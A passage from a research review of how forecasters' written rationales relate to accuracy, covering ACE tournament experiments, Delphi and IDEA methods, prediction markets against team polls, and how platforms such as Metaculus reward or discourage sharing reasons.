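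A cruder approach is to give more weight to people who write more. The system in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) favoured forecasters who wrote longer rationales with more sources and numbers, along with those who had good records and updated in small steps. In ACE, rationale length correlated at 0.24 with a forecaster's accuracy but hardly at all with the accuracy of a single forecast. Length might therefore help identify diligent people, but it isn't a reason to trust a particular forecast more.

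### What human readers reward

In the last ACE season, forecasters rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 against CHAMPS KNOW, a training checklist that covers comparison classes, updating, rare events and other good practices. These ratings came from the same tips that Schwartz's group had studied. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared the average ratings of 5,190 rationales, each rated at least three times, with a composite fitted on the three earlier seasons.

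The ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the composite. At the level of forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 for the ratings and 0.50 for the composite, but with 141 people the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.097). A looser inclusion rule, which admitted 242 people, gave a clearer gap, 0.36 compared with 0.48.

Readers tended to like the patterns that went with accuracy and dislike those that didn't, but their main mistake was to give the patterns the wrong weights. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated with its rating at 0.62, although length had no useful relation to the accuracy of the forecast. Readers paid almost no attention to Extreme Confidence, the strongest warning sign. They also disagreed with each other a great deal, with two readers' ratings of the same rationales correlating at 0.33 on average.

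The comparison was somewhat unfair to the readers, though. They didn't see the forecaster's probability, so they couldn't judge how well it fitted the reasons, which was the composite's best marker. They also rated adherence to a checklist, while the researchers had fitted the composite directly to accuracy. People who saw the probability and tried to guess who would be right might have done better.

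### A second dataset

The ACE questions had resolved by 2015, and GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so that data may have included the outcomes of many of them. If the model had learned that an event never happened, it might have found more bias in the rationales of people who expected it. Strong correlations between its assessments and forecast accuracy would then partly reflect memorized outcomes.

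To test this, the researchers applied the ACE weights unchanged to an experiment whose questions resolved in summer 2025. Its 3,143 participants gave ranges for numerical quantities instead of probabilities, and the analysis used forecasts they made before any contact with a team. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. This is good evidence that memory doesn't explain most of the ACE result, but weaker evidence of how widely the markers apply, because the 42,809 rationales concern only 24 questions.

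Human readers did much better this time. Their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did, at 0.19 against 0.16. This may be because their instructions were to rate how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. They still favoured longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.53 between rating and length. The composite was still clearly better at predicting the accuracy of forecasters, at 0.46 against 0.33. So a language model has been better than people in both datasets at judging a forecaster from many rationales, but it isn't reliably better at judging a single rationale.

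### When a track record is available

An organiser who already has scores from past questions has less need for any of this. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues used one ACE season to predict the next. These are the average correlations with accuracy in the later season:

| Measure | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
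| EQM composite | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy was easily the best predictor of who would forecast well. The EQM composite was about as good a predictor as the size of people's updates, but its 0.55 partly reflects how many questions people answered as well as what they wrote. In this comparison, the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, and the model behind the composite also used the number of questions.

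The composite had a slight advantage for single forecasts, where it can detect a careless rationale from a normally careful person. It would be most useful to an organiser who has new forecasters or questions that won't resolve for years.

### Training, rewards and distant questions

All these correlations would arise if good reasoning improved forecasts. They would also arise if careful people both wrote better rationales and forecast better for unrelated reasons, such as following the news more closely. Some people may also settle on a number first and find reasons afterwards.

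ACE offers a partial test, because the organisers randomly chose some forecasters for training in probability. Among newcomers in the last three seasons, the 214 who received it scored higher than the 199 who didn't on five patterns, including Statistical Reasoning and Fact Based. The two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 and −0.13 on the standardised scale. A small benefit could go undetected in a sample of this size, and Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found a benefit of 0.09 across a broader set of ACE forecasters. Still, the training's effect on how people wrote was much clearer than its effect on their accuracy.

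Rewards could widen that gap. None of the forecasters in these archives was trying to get a high score from GPT-4o, and language models that judge text are often easy to manipulate. Once forecasters know that sounding certain lowers their score and mentioning the deadline raises it, they can easily adjust both without thinking any further about the question. The nearest evidence comes from the last ACE season, when the organisers judged some people partly or wholly on how well their rationales followed the checklist. Allowing for training and teamwork, those people wrote about 21 more words per rationale, but their accuracy was only 0.04 standard deviations higher, compared with a gain of 0.18 for working in a team. Neither ACE study tests whether good rationales still went with good forecasts among the people judged this way.

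The weights may also be wrong for long-range questions about AI. ACE questions were open for weeks or months, and forecasters could often look up similar past events. Timing got a high weight in that setting, where noticing that a deadline was close could be enough to answer a question, but it can't help much with a forecast about 2070.

The researchers dropped ten patterns because almost no ACE rationale showed them. These included breaking a problem into parts and estimating each, and examining whether a source is reliable. Both seem more important for a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which has no close precedent and on which people cite very different authorities. An organiser can score rationales for such a question today, because the markers don't depend on the outcome, but neither habit would count towards the existing composite score.

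## Controlled experiments on writing and sharing reasons

Tournament archives show that people who explain their forecasts well also tend to forecast well, but they can't show whether writing the explanation helped. Experiments can test this because researchers choose who explains, who reads the explanations and how to combine the forecasts. Explaining a forecast might help readers but not the writer, and a group that shares excellent reasons might still produce a worse combined forecast than a market whose traders share none.

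### Scoring people on their reasons

The largest experiment took place in the last ACE season, from August 2014 to June 2015. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament, gave 1,850 people a 90-minute course built around the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. They then answered up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. Everyone could write rationales. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of score:

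- The accuracy group received Brier scores.
- The process group received a score from 0 to 100 that ignored accuracy. Half of it came from activity that had gone with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often, citing links and opening news stories. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each rationale was and how well it applied the checklist.
- The hybrid group received both scores, with equal weight.

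The Brier scores in the table and in the other ACE experiments below add up the squared errors for every possible answer. They range from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question they are twice what the version used so far would give.

| Scored on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

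The process group's average forecast was clearly worse than the accuracy group's, by 0.23 standard deviations, and worse than the hybrid group's by 0.15. The gap between the accuracy and process groups widened during the season. For individuals, the penalty was only 0.018 on the Brier scale, which was barely significant. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues combined the process and hybrid groups when they analysed the same season, and found that the combined group was slightly more accurate. It is unclear whether process scoring makes individuals less accurate, but there is no sign that it makes them much more accurate.

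Differences in feedback may be a simple explanation for both the gap between the groups and its growth. The accuracy group received new Brier scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how questions had turned out but didn't see its own Brier scores until the season ended. People who can see their errors have a better chance of correcting them. Another possible explanation is that people who have to follow a checklist stop looking for better methods. Workplace evidence doesn't fit this well, since in two surveys of employees and a laboratory experiment people explored more when they had to answer for their process.

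Rewarding practices that have correlated with accuracy in the past may not improve forecasts. In all three groups, people who said they had applied more of the checklist were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to apply it and did so more diligently than the accuracy group, but its combined forecasts were the worst. Deliberate gaming probably isn't the reason, because the researchers kept the exact activity measures secret.

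Readers did benefit from process scoring. The process group's rationales led to 106 updates per 1,000 readings, compared with 82 for the accuracy group's. The updates improved accuracy 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group the writer was in. The 85% figure probably overstates how much the rationales helped, because forecasts tend to improve anyway as a deadline approaches, and some readers may have been responding to the news. But those effects should be similar across all three groups, so the extra updates are reasonable evidence that process scoring made rationales more useful.

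The hybrid score looks best for an organiser who wants both accurate forecasts and useful reasons. Individual forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on accuracy alone, and their rationales were almost as persuasive as the process group's.

The experiment tested scoring people on their reasons rather than just asking for them, since no group was randomly assigned to forecast without being able to give reasons. The researchers compared the accuracy group with people who received no feedback on accuracy or process, whose average forecast scored 0.41. But those people had joined through a separate platform and had no training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of giving reasons.

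The usual argument for judging people by their process is that it protects them from bad luck. This matters a lot for AI questions, where a forecaster may wait years for a handful of outcomes. But an accounting experiment, *Taking the Blinders Off*, also found a drawback to judging managers this way in a task that involved forecasting. The ACE result probably favours scoring accuracy more than a result from an AI panel would, because more than 130 questions in ACE resolved within ten months, and accuracy feedback can't teach forecasters much when no questions resolve.

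### Reading reasons or only numbers

The Delphi method is well suited to testing whether reasons help readers, because a researcher can vary only the feedback given between rounds.

In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Gene Rowe and George Wright had people forecast economic and political events under three conditions. Accuracy improved between rounds in all three, including the one where people got no feedback and forecast again. Forecasting a second time therefore helps by itself, so a study that only compares forecasts before and after a discussion will overstate the discussion's effect.

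According to a review summarised in *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but became more accurate when they did. People who saw only statistics, or who only repeated the task, did not become more accurate when they changed their forecasts. The review also describes an experiment in which adding reasons to a median and a range gave more accurate results.

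This finding fits the idea that reasons help people decide whom to believe. Suppose a forecaster says 20% and learns that the group's median is 60%. With only the number, she has to guess whether the others know something she doesn't or have all made the same mistake. Seeing their reasons, she can stay at 20% if they are weak or move toward 60% if someone cites a report she hasn't read. But the evidence is thin. According to the same summary, Delphi experiments differ in their feedback, participants and questions, so one result is a poor guide to another version of the method.

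Other experiments have used outcomes that are easier to measure than accuracy. In a Delphi study, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts both rationales and summary statistics, and gave others only rationales. They measured how many experts dropped out, how much opinions changed and how much agreement increased. These results are useful for running a panel, but agreement can increase because people have learned something or because they have given in.

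Delphi experiments also tend to be too small. A group produces one combined forecast, so a study of 100 people in groups of ten has only ten results to compare. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculate that a proper comparison of groups of five with groups of nine would take 60 groups of each size, or 840 people. The two earlier experiments they found on Delphi group size had at most seven groups per condition, too few to detect a moderate effect.

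### Discussion followed by a private estimate

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modern relative of Delphi. Each expert researches the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees everyone's estimates and reasons and discusses them, mainly to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. The experts don't have to agree, and each makes a second private estimate after the discussion. The organiser combines these second estimates mathematically.

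The design tries to draw out the evidence that a discussion can provide without the pressure to conform. But the discussion, the chance to reconsider and the method of combining the estimates can each improve the result, so an organiser has to separate their effects to know whether the reasons were worth collecting. According to Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, researchers broadly agree that structured groups reduce bias, but still disagree about whether to give more weight to experts with better records.

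The repliCATS project used IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. It was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Participants gave a probability and their reasons, saw what others in the group had written, and revised.

Most participants had no track record on such questions, so the project looked for other signs of whose forecasts deserved more weight, including the number of distinct reasons a person gave. Suppose Ana says 40% and gives four reasons, Ben says 60% and gives two, and Carla says 80% and gives one. The plain average is 60%. Weighting each forecast by its number of reasons gives (4 × 40 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 80) / 7, or about 51%.

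Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared this rule with many others on three datasets. The others used signs such as prior knowledge, willingness to change one's mind and how narrow a range someone gave. Most of the rules were more accurate than the plain average and the median, but they differed little from each other. Counting reasons is therefore a sensible option when nobody has a track record, though it has no clear advantage over signs that need no reading.

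The weights came from forecasts people had already made, so the comparison doesn't show that asking for more reasons would improve anyone's forecast. The number of reasons may mostly identify people who put in more effort. Weighting by that number would also be easy to exploit, because Carla could quadruple her influence by splitting one reason into four, unless somebody checked that the four were distinct. Ana's four reasons might also all come from one article that Ben has read too, in which case the rule gives the most weight to evidence the group already has.

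After ACE, IARPA funded a programme called CREATE to develop online tools for structured reasoning. Its tests mainly measured the quality of written analyses of intelligence problems, many of which had no future event to score. One of its tools, BARD, guided people through building a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In a laboratory experiment, beginners who used BARD solved complicated probability problems correctly more often than people who had only general training in probabilistic reasoning.

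That is encouraging for the step from evidence to conclusion, which is hard to judge from a rationale's wording. But the experimenters supplied the relevant facts and knew the correct answers. A forecaster working on an AI question has to find the facts first and may have no good way to put probabilities on the diagram.

### Random assignment to markets or polls

A prediction market and a Delphi panel differ in whether people share reasons, but also in how people earn rewards and how the organiser combines their forecasts into one. Comparing the two shows which method works better overall, but gives only weak evidence about why.

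The main experiment, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), covered 261 events over two earlier ACE seasons. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to what they call prediction polls, in which people submit probabilities and receive Brier scores. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams of up to 15, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

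Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result for over- or underconfidence. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

The shared reasons don't explain all of this. The team polls needed the statistics to win, and the statistics use only numbers and track records. The markets were also at a disadvantage because traders had to find each other through an order book. In the second season, Atanasov's team randomly assigned more than 1,300 traders to an order-book market or one that used Hanson's automated market maker. The automated version was more accurate over 147 questions, particularly where few people traded.

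Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, report both that experiment and a fairer rematch, in which team polls faced markets with the automated market maker on 136 questions. They ran the comparison once with ordinary forecasters and once with superforecasters. These are the average Brier scores:

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| 834 ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
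| 261 superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Team polls did slightly better in both rows, but the overall difference of 0.015 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters improved the score by 0.045, three times as much. A simple average of the superforecasters' polls had a Brier score 15% lower than the full statistical treatment of the ordinary forecasters' polls. The comparison between systems is weaker evidence for superforecasters, because many of them chose their own system or stayed in the one they knew.

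At most a small part of a tournament's accuracy comes from letting teammates talk. Nearly half of the superforecasters' advantage over the market came from discrimination, or giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. The rest came from better calibration, which a formula can improve without using anyone's reasons. Among ordinary forecasters, the teams discriminated slightly worse than the market.

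The researchers extremized the polls of both kinds of team, using strengths estimated from earlier seasons. An average of 70% became 78% for ordinary teams but only 75% for superforecaster teams. This hints that sharing information matters, since in theory a group needs less extremizing when its members have already pooled what they know. But superforecasters may instead need less because their forecasts start closer to the right answer.

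The Good Judgment Project also asked some traders to state a probability whenever they placed an order. These stated beliefs, when combined using the same kind of statistics, were at least as accurate as the market prices, and using both was better than using prices alone. A market that doesn't ask traders for their probabilities therefore loses useful information, apart from anything their reasons might add.

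### Meetings, Delphi groups and small markets

Small groups are a harder test for markets, and probably a more relevant one for specialised AI questions that only a few people can answer well. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members. The groups estimated ten facts, such as the percentage of the US population aged 65 and over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

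Eleven groups used each of four methods. Some groups held an ordinary meeting. Others used the nominal group technique, in which people estimate alone, talk, and estimate alone again. The Delphi groups exchanged estimates and optional comments by computer. The market groups traded with play money and couldn't explain their trades.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Compared with meetings, question by question |
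|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on two, no clear difference on eight |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | Better on one, worse on one |
| Markets | 7.07 | Worse on three, no clear difference on seven |
| Meetings | 7.21 | |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, and only Delphi clearly beat a simple average of its members' initial estimates. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the markets did worse because traders couldn't explain their reasoning. They mention chat rooms as a possible remedy, though nobody had tested whether these improve accuracy. The experiment can't confirm their explanation, because the students also found markets the most difficult method to use, and each had at most an hour to learn.

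Sharing reasons had little chance of helping on this task because Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. If five students all half remember the same fact, they can't learn much by discussing it.

Experiments that give people different information are closer to the situation in which sharing should help. Healy and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction markets*, found that a repeated poll beat an order-book market in laboratory groups when there were few traders and the information was complex. Poll participants saw each other's numbers, not written arguments, so the result is stronger evidence against thin markets than for rationales. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term questions. It also concludes that markets are most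 useful when several members of a group have valid information.

Many rounds of exchange may add little. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, existing work groups made real sales forecasts by four methods, all of which beat the average of their members' biased initial forecasts. One of the two largest improvements came in the first round of Delphi. The other came from picking the member whose initial forecast the group thought was best, which suggests that some groups could recognise good judgment.

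### Herding and repeated reasons

The main argument against sharing reasons is that it makes people's errors more alike. Averaging forecasts works partly because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. If everyone reads the same confident argument first, they may all err in the same direction, and averaging won't cancel the error. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that some people will give an obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question after hearing everyone else give it.

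Forecasting experiments so far give this worry less support than one might expect. Delphi and IDEA both collect private estimates before participants see each other's views, and keep the final estimates private too. In Graefe and Armstrong's study, the Delphi groups ended up more accurate than the average of their members' initial independent estimates. In the last ACE season, random assignment to a team improved individual accuracy. If herding did harm in those teams, the benefits of working together outweighed the harm. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude from the wider literature that people are most likely to be right to change their minds when the group is varied and protects minority opinions.

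Bolger and colleagues tested the pressure to agree with a majority more directly. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events. After each answer, participants saw between 6 and 18 answers that supposedly came from the rest of their group, each with a rationale. Two thirds of these answers always disagreed with the participant's. The researchers had collected the rationales beforehand from 30 other people, which let them control what everyone saw.

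The share of people who switched when facing an opposing majority fell as the group grew from 7 to 10, then rose as it grew to 19. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness switched more often. Group size had no effect on how much switching improved accuracy. This result is hard to apply to real groups because participants who were right at first faced a wrong majority as reliably as those who were wrong faced a right one.

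Half of the participants saw many versions of a single rationale for each side, while the others saw three different rationales for each side. Bolger and colleagues found no overall difference in how often the two groups changed their answers. This result is more worrying, because a careful reader should learn more from three reasons than from one reason reworded.

In the *Tell Me Why* model, rationales help only if readers count overlapping evidence once, and there was no sign that participants in Bolger's experiment did so. The test isn't decisive, since the three rationales may not have contained much more evidence than the single rationale, and nobody paid participants to look for duplicates. Still, an organiser probably shouldn't assume that people who read 18 rationales will work out which ones came from the same source. Asking forecasters to list their sources separately would make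 overlap much easier to check.

Groups may also fail to bring out the most helpful evidence. Bolger and colleagues note that people in groups often concentrate on what everybody already knows and leave out what only they know. More discussion can then increase confidence without adding information. One of the small experiments on Delphi group size compared groups of 3, 7 and 11, and the larger groups were slightly less accurate and more confident.

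### Persuasive arguments and reading time

Persuasive but wrong arguments are a risk, although in the ACE results most updates after reading a rationale were in the right direction. But process scoring made rationales more persuasive without making each update more helpful, and Schwartz's group found almost no relation between a tip's rating and the improvement that followed. Readers seem to benefit from reasons on average but seem poor at judging which ones help. An organiser who shows people only the highest-rated rationales may therefore leave out some of the most useful ones.

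It is easier to establish how much time sharing reasons takes. In the last ACE season, according to Karvetski and colleagues, forecasters made 105,780 ratings of 9,831 rationales. At one minute each, that is more than 1,700 hours of reading and rating. Delphi panels can also take weeks, and they lose the evidence of experts who don't return for the second round. An organiser who only wants a more accurate forecast would probably gain more by spending that time finding better forecasters, which mattered three times as much in the 2024 comparison as the choice between a market and a team poll.

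## Forecasting platforms in use: what prediction markets and tournaments keep

Traders and tournament entrants on public platforms choose whether to explain their forecasts, whereas in an experiment researchers decide who has to. How much anyone can learn from an AI forecast a year later therefore depends on what people chose to write and what the platform stored.

### A FrontierMath question one year on

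Suppose someone in May 2027 wants to know why Polymarket's price implied a 23% chance of a 90% FrontierMath score in May 2026. They can look up the price on any day, including the day Epoch AI posted its notice about errors. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so they can see which accounts bought and sold, and how much. But they still have to guess what each buyer believed. Traders can post comments, but nothing connects a comment to the trades that moved the price.

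Manifold shows usernames beside bets, so a reader can sometimes match a bet with the same person's comment. Kalshi didn't get approval to host comments until about 2024.

Metaculus keeps more. Its headline number, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Roughly the square root of the number of forecasters must update to change it substantially, which is about 17 people on the FrontierMath question with 293 forecasters. Readers can follow this median over time and see how widely forecasts were spread. They can also read the comments and any "key factors", which are short claims that users attach to a question and rate for their impact. However, Metaculus removes a person's comments if they close their account and ask for their information to be deleted.

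| What a reader may want to know | Polymarket | Metaculus | Good Judgment Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability on a given day | Price history | History of the median | History of the consensus |
| What each person believed | A guess from their trades | The spread of forecasts, and any number in a comment | Each person's probabilities |
| Why they believed it | Optional comments | Optional comments and key factors | Optional rationales |

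Metaculus also has a way to record part of a rationale as numbers. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the probability of an event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. The two bettors who both said 23%, one doubting the models and the other doubting that Epoch AI would repair the test, would give very different probabilities assuming that Epoch AI repairs the test. Metaculus annuls the half of each pair whose condition turns out false, so only the other half can be scored.

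Written reasons also helped explain why the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low in the survey of 2025 AI forecasts. Epoch AI guessed from a few dozen rationales that some people hadn't extrapolated existing trends, and that many had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test. These errors need different corrections, and a price history could not have distinguished between them.

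Platforms have tried to make long comment threads easier to use. *Metaculus Introduces AI-Powered Community Insights* (2023) describes GPT-4 summaries that group similar forecasts with the arguments for them. INFER, the successor to the policy forecasting site CSET-Foretell, also added summaries. Such summaries can only condense what people have written, so they don't help with a question that has no comments.

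Outside companies also write reasons for market prices. Octagon AI published a page on how high an AI score would rise, which gave two probabilities and a one-sentence reason for each threshold. For a score of at least 1,700, the probabilities were 12% and 8.5%, and the reason given, that several breakthroughs would have to occur, is consistent with both. For at least 1,500, the probabilities were 1% and 99.9%, and the reason given was that the score was assured. A reader can infer that the 1% is the number to distrust, but the page's reason includes no evidence that anyone could check.

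### Why people keep evidence to themselves

A trader can profit from private evidence by trading before the price reflects it. Suppose a trader learned in May 2026 that Epoch AI was about to repair FrontierMath, and raised her estimate to 60%. If she bought 1,000 shares at an average of 35 cents, she would expect to gain $250. If she posted the news first, the price might jump to 60 cents before she could buy. After buying, she would want everyone to know, because she could then sell at 60 cents without waiting for December.

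The same motive can lead people to publish false evidence. In July 2017, a supposed polling firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day, then ended at 70. Sempere and Lawsen quote a report in which a political scientist suspects that the poll was meant mainly to fool the press and secondarily to make a profit. Either way, anyone who had bet against Stabenow before the poll came out could have made money.

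Tournament entrants have a more lasting reason to stay silent, because they can't sell their position after sharing what they know. Metaculus ranks entrants by Peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, so all the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Suppose Ana has good reason to say 80% while everyone else says 50%. She expects to gain about 19 points, but that drops to zero if she posts her reason and persuades everyone.

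In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen found behaviour that fits this incentive. Most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. Half of Metaculus' top ten forecasters had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, although one had commented on 60%. One top-ten forecaster reported cutting back on comments, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better for them not to share. This evidence is suggestive, but writing takes time, and some of these forecasters might have written little even without prizes.

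Forecasters on Good Judgment Open who don't share their reasons still reveal some information, because rivals can see their probabilities. If someone with a strong record suddenly moves to 100%, that suggests the forecaster knows something. Rivals can copy the number, but they can't tell whether it rests on evidence they haven't seen.

The timing of scoring also affects the incentive to share evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which includes questions on AI, awards its $10,000 prize pool based on a single snapshot of forecasts on 17 January. Entrants have a reason to withhold evidence until then, but sharing it afterwards can't reduce their winnings.

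### Prizes that reward exaggeration

A prize for the top few places also distorts the probabilities that forecasters report, as in MacKay's football tournament. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80% by her own estimate.

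Andrew Landgraf exploited this to win a 2017 contest for predicting college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle. He modelled the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 other players. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. With ten or more questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

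Metaculus has since changed how it divides prizes. Under a formula it introduced in 2021, one person sometimes won more than 90% of a prize pool. Since March 2024, new tournaments have divided the pool in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and people with negative totals receive nothing. *New Tournament Scoring*, which Sylvain wrote for Metaculus, applies both rules to past tournaments. Under the new rule, the winner's average share falls from 41% to 21%, while the top ten's combined share rises from 61% to 73%.

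Metaculus calls the new rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. It adds this qualification because squaring rewards risk. For someone with 300 points, gaining 100 adds 70,000 to the square, while losing 100 subtracts only 50,000, so an even gamble raises the square on average. For someone with 3,000 points, the same gamble adds 610,000 or subtracts 590,000, which is nearly balanced. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50, which gives people just under that threshold another reason to gamble.

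The new rule doesn't remove the penalty for sharing. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain describes five forecasters with a $1,000 pool, three of whom win $762, $190 and $48. If the leader gave the third-place forecaster advice worth 100 points, Peer scoring would take 25 points from each of the other four. The leader's prize would fall to about $738, and the third-place forecaster's would rise to about $86. Helping one rival costs the leader only about $24, but a public comment may help all of them.

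Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery instead, in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how their score compares with the average of everyone else's. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes the probability is 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Honest reporting is her best strategy, but the result of one question is close to a coin toss. The researchers therefore run a separate lottery for every question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chances still add up to 100%, so a forecaster who helps a rival still lowers their own chance.

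Good Judgment Open had a different flaw in 2021. It averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time the question was open, so a question that ended early gave full weight to the first few forecasts. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves No. Sempere and Lawsen show that the best opening forecast under this rule was 74%. Many AI questions have the same form, because they resolve Yes as soon as a model reaches a target but resolve No only at the deadline. Metaculus avoids the problem by counting the time left after an early resolution as zero. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the flaw and that its professional superforecasters used a platform with a proper score.

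### Paying for comments

Platforms have tried to offset the incentive to stay silent by rewarding reasons directly. *Announcing the Bentham Prize* describes an early Metaculus scheme that paid $300, $200 and $100 every two weeks for the most valuable contributions, including comments, models, datasets and links to sources.

Tournaments can also require comments. After a thin first round, the organisers of Metaculus' $50,000 Forecasting AI Progress tournament made everyone publish at least three comments in later rounds. Sempere and Lawsen point out that entrants still knew that sharing their insights would help rivals. Someone could meet the requirement with three minor remarks and keep their best evidence private.

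A contest can avoid this conflict by paying only for comments. *Forecast With GiveWell* offered ten prizes, totaling $3,500, for comments on questions about grants by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* reports that five people won the ten prizes between them, and that one reached the $1,500 cap. GiveWell welcomed the outside feedback, but the list of winners doesn't show whether the comments improved anyone's forecasts or changed a grant.

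The Metaculus Cup, a regular tournament on current events, pays for both forecasts and comments. *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool* sets aside $3,500 for forecasts and $1,500 for the ten best comments, with $300 for first place. That $300 would easily cover the $24 that advice cost the leader in the earlier example, although most comments win nothing. Metaculus also asked forecasters whether anyone would reach the $750 cap on comment winnings in summer 2025. Nobody did, but at least five serious competitors appear in the key factors on Metaculus' *Will a participant reach the $750 comment prize cap*, so the prize evidently attracted some competition.

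Metaculus also gives medals for comments, ranking commenters by h-index, the largest N for which someone has N comments with at least N upvotes each. One comment with 100 upvotes scores 1, fifty comments with 2 upvotes each score 2, and ten with 10 upvotes each score 10. Metaculus chose this measure because total upvotes would reward many poor comments and average upvotes would discourage people from writing. It also uses the comment rankings, along with accuracy, to choose the Pro Forecasters it pays to write rationales for its clients.

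Metaculus's weekly Top Comments contest ranks comments by ordinary upvotes (40%), votes from readers who say a comment changed their mind (40%) and votes on key factors (20%). It counts only votes from the first seven days, so it rewards comments for popularity and persuasion, usually long before anyone knows the outcome. In ACE, readers' ratings were a poor guide to which tips helped. Once the questions resolve, Metaculus could check whether its own votes are a better guide by comparing the accuracy of readers' forecasts before and after they pressed the "change my mind" button.

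Sempere and Lawsen suggest multiplying a forecaster's score on a question if judges find their comment useful, so that a helpful-sounding comment earns little when the forecast is poor. They also suggest paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast. This works only if each forecaster's payment depends directly on the scores, because dividing a fixed pool would make them rivals again. Without a fixed pool, the sponsor can't know the total cost in advance, which makes the idea hard to fund.

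### Machine rationales that settled questions

The clearest example of reasons correcting a platform comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor US democracy. The group runs a Metaculus tournament on threats to democracy, with a $10,000 prize pool. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares the tournament's forecasts with those of three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, which also supplied written rationales.

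On several questions, Preseen or FutureSearch gave a high probability because its rationale cited evidence that the event might already have happened:

| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior military leader joins an election campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Resolved Yes |
| A firm gets a $100 million benefit after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Resolved Yes |
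| A state loses its law against lawsuits that deter public participation | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Left open |
| The Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Left open |
| The administration alters or delays a major economic indicator | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Left open |
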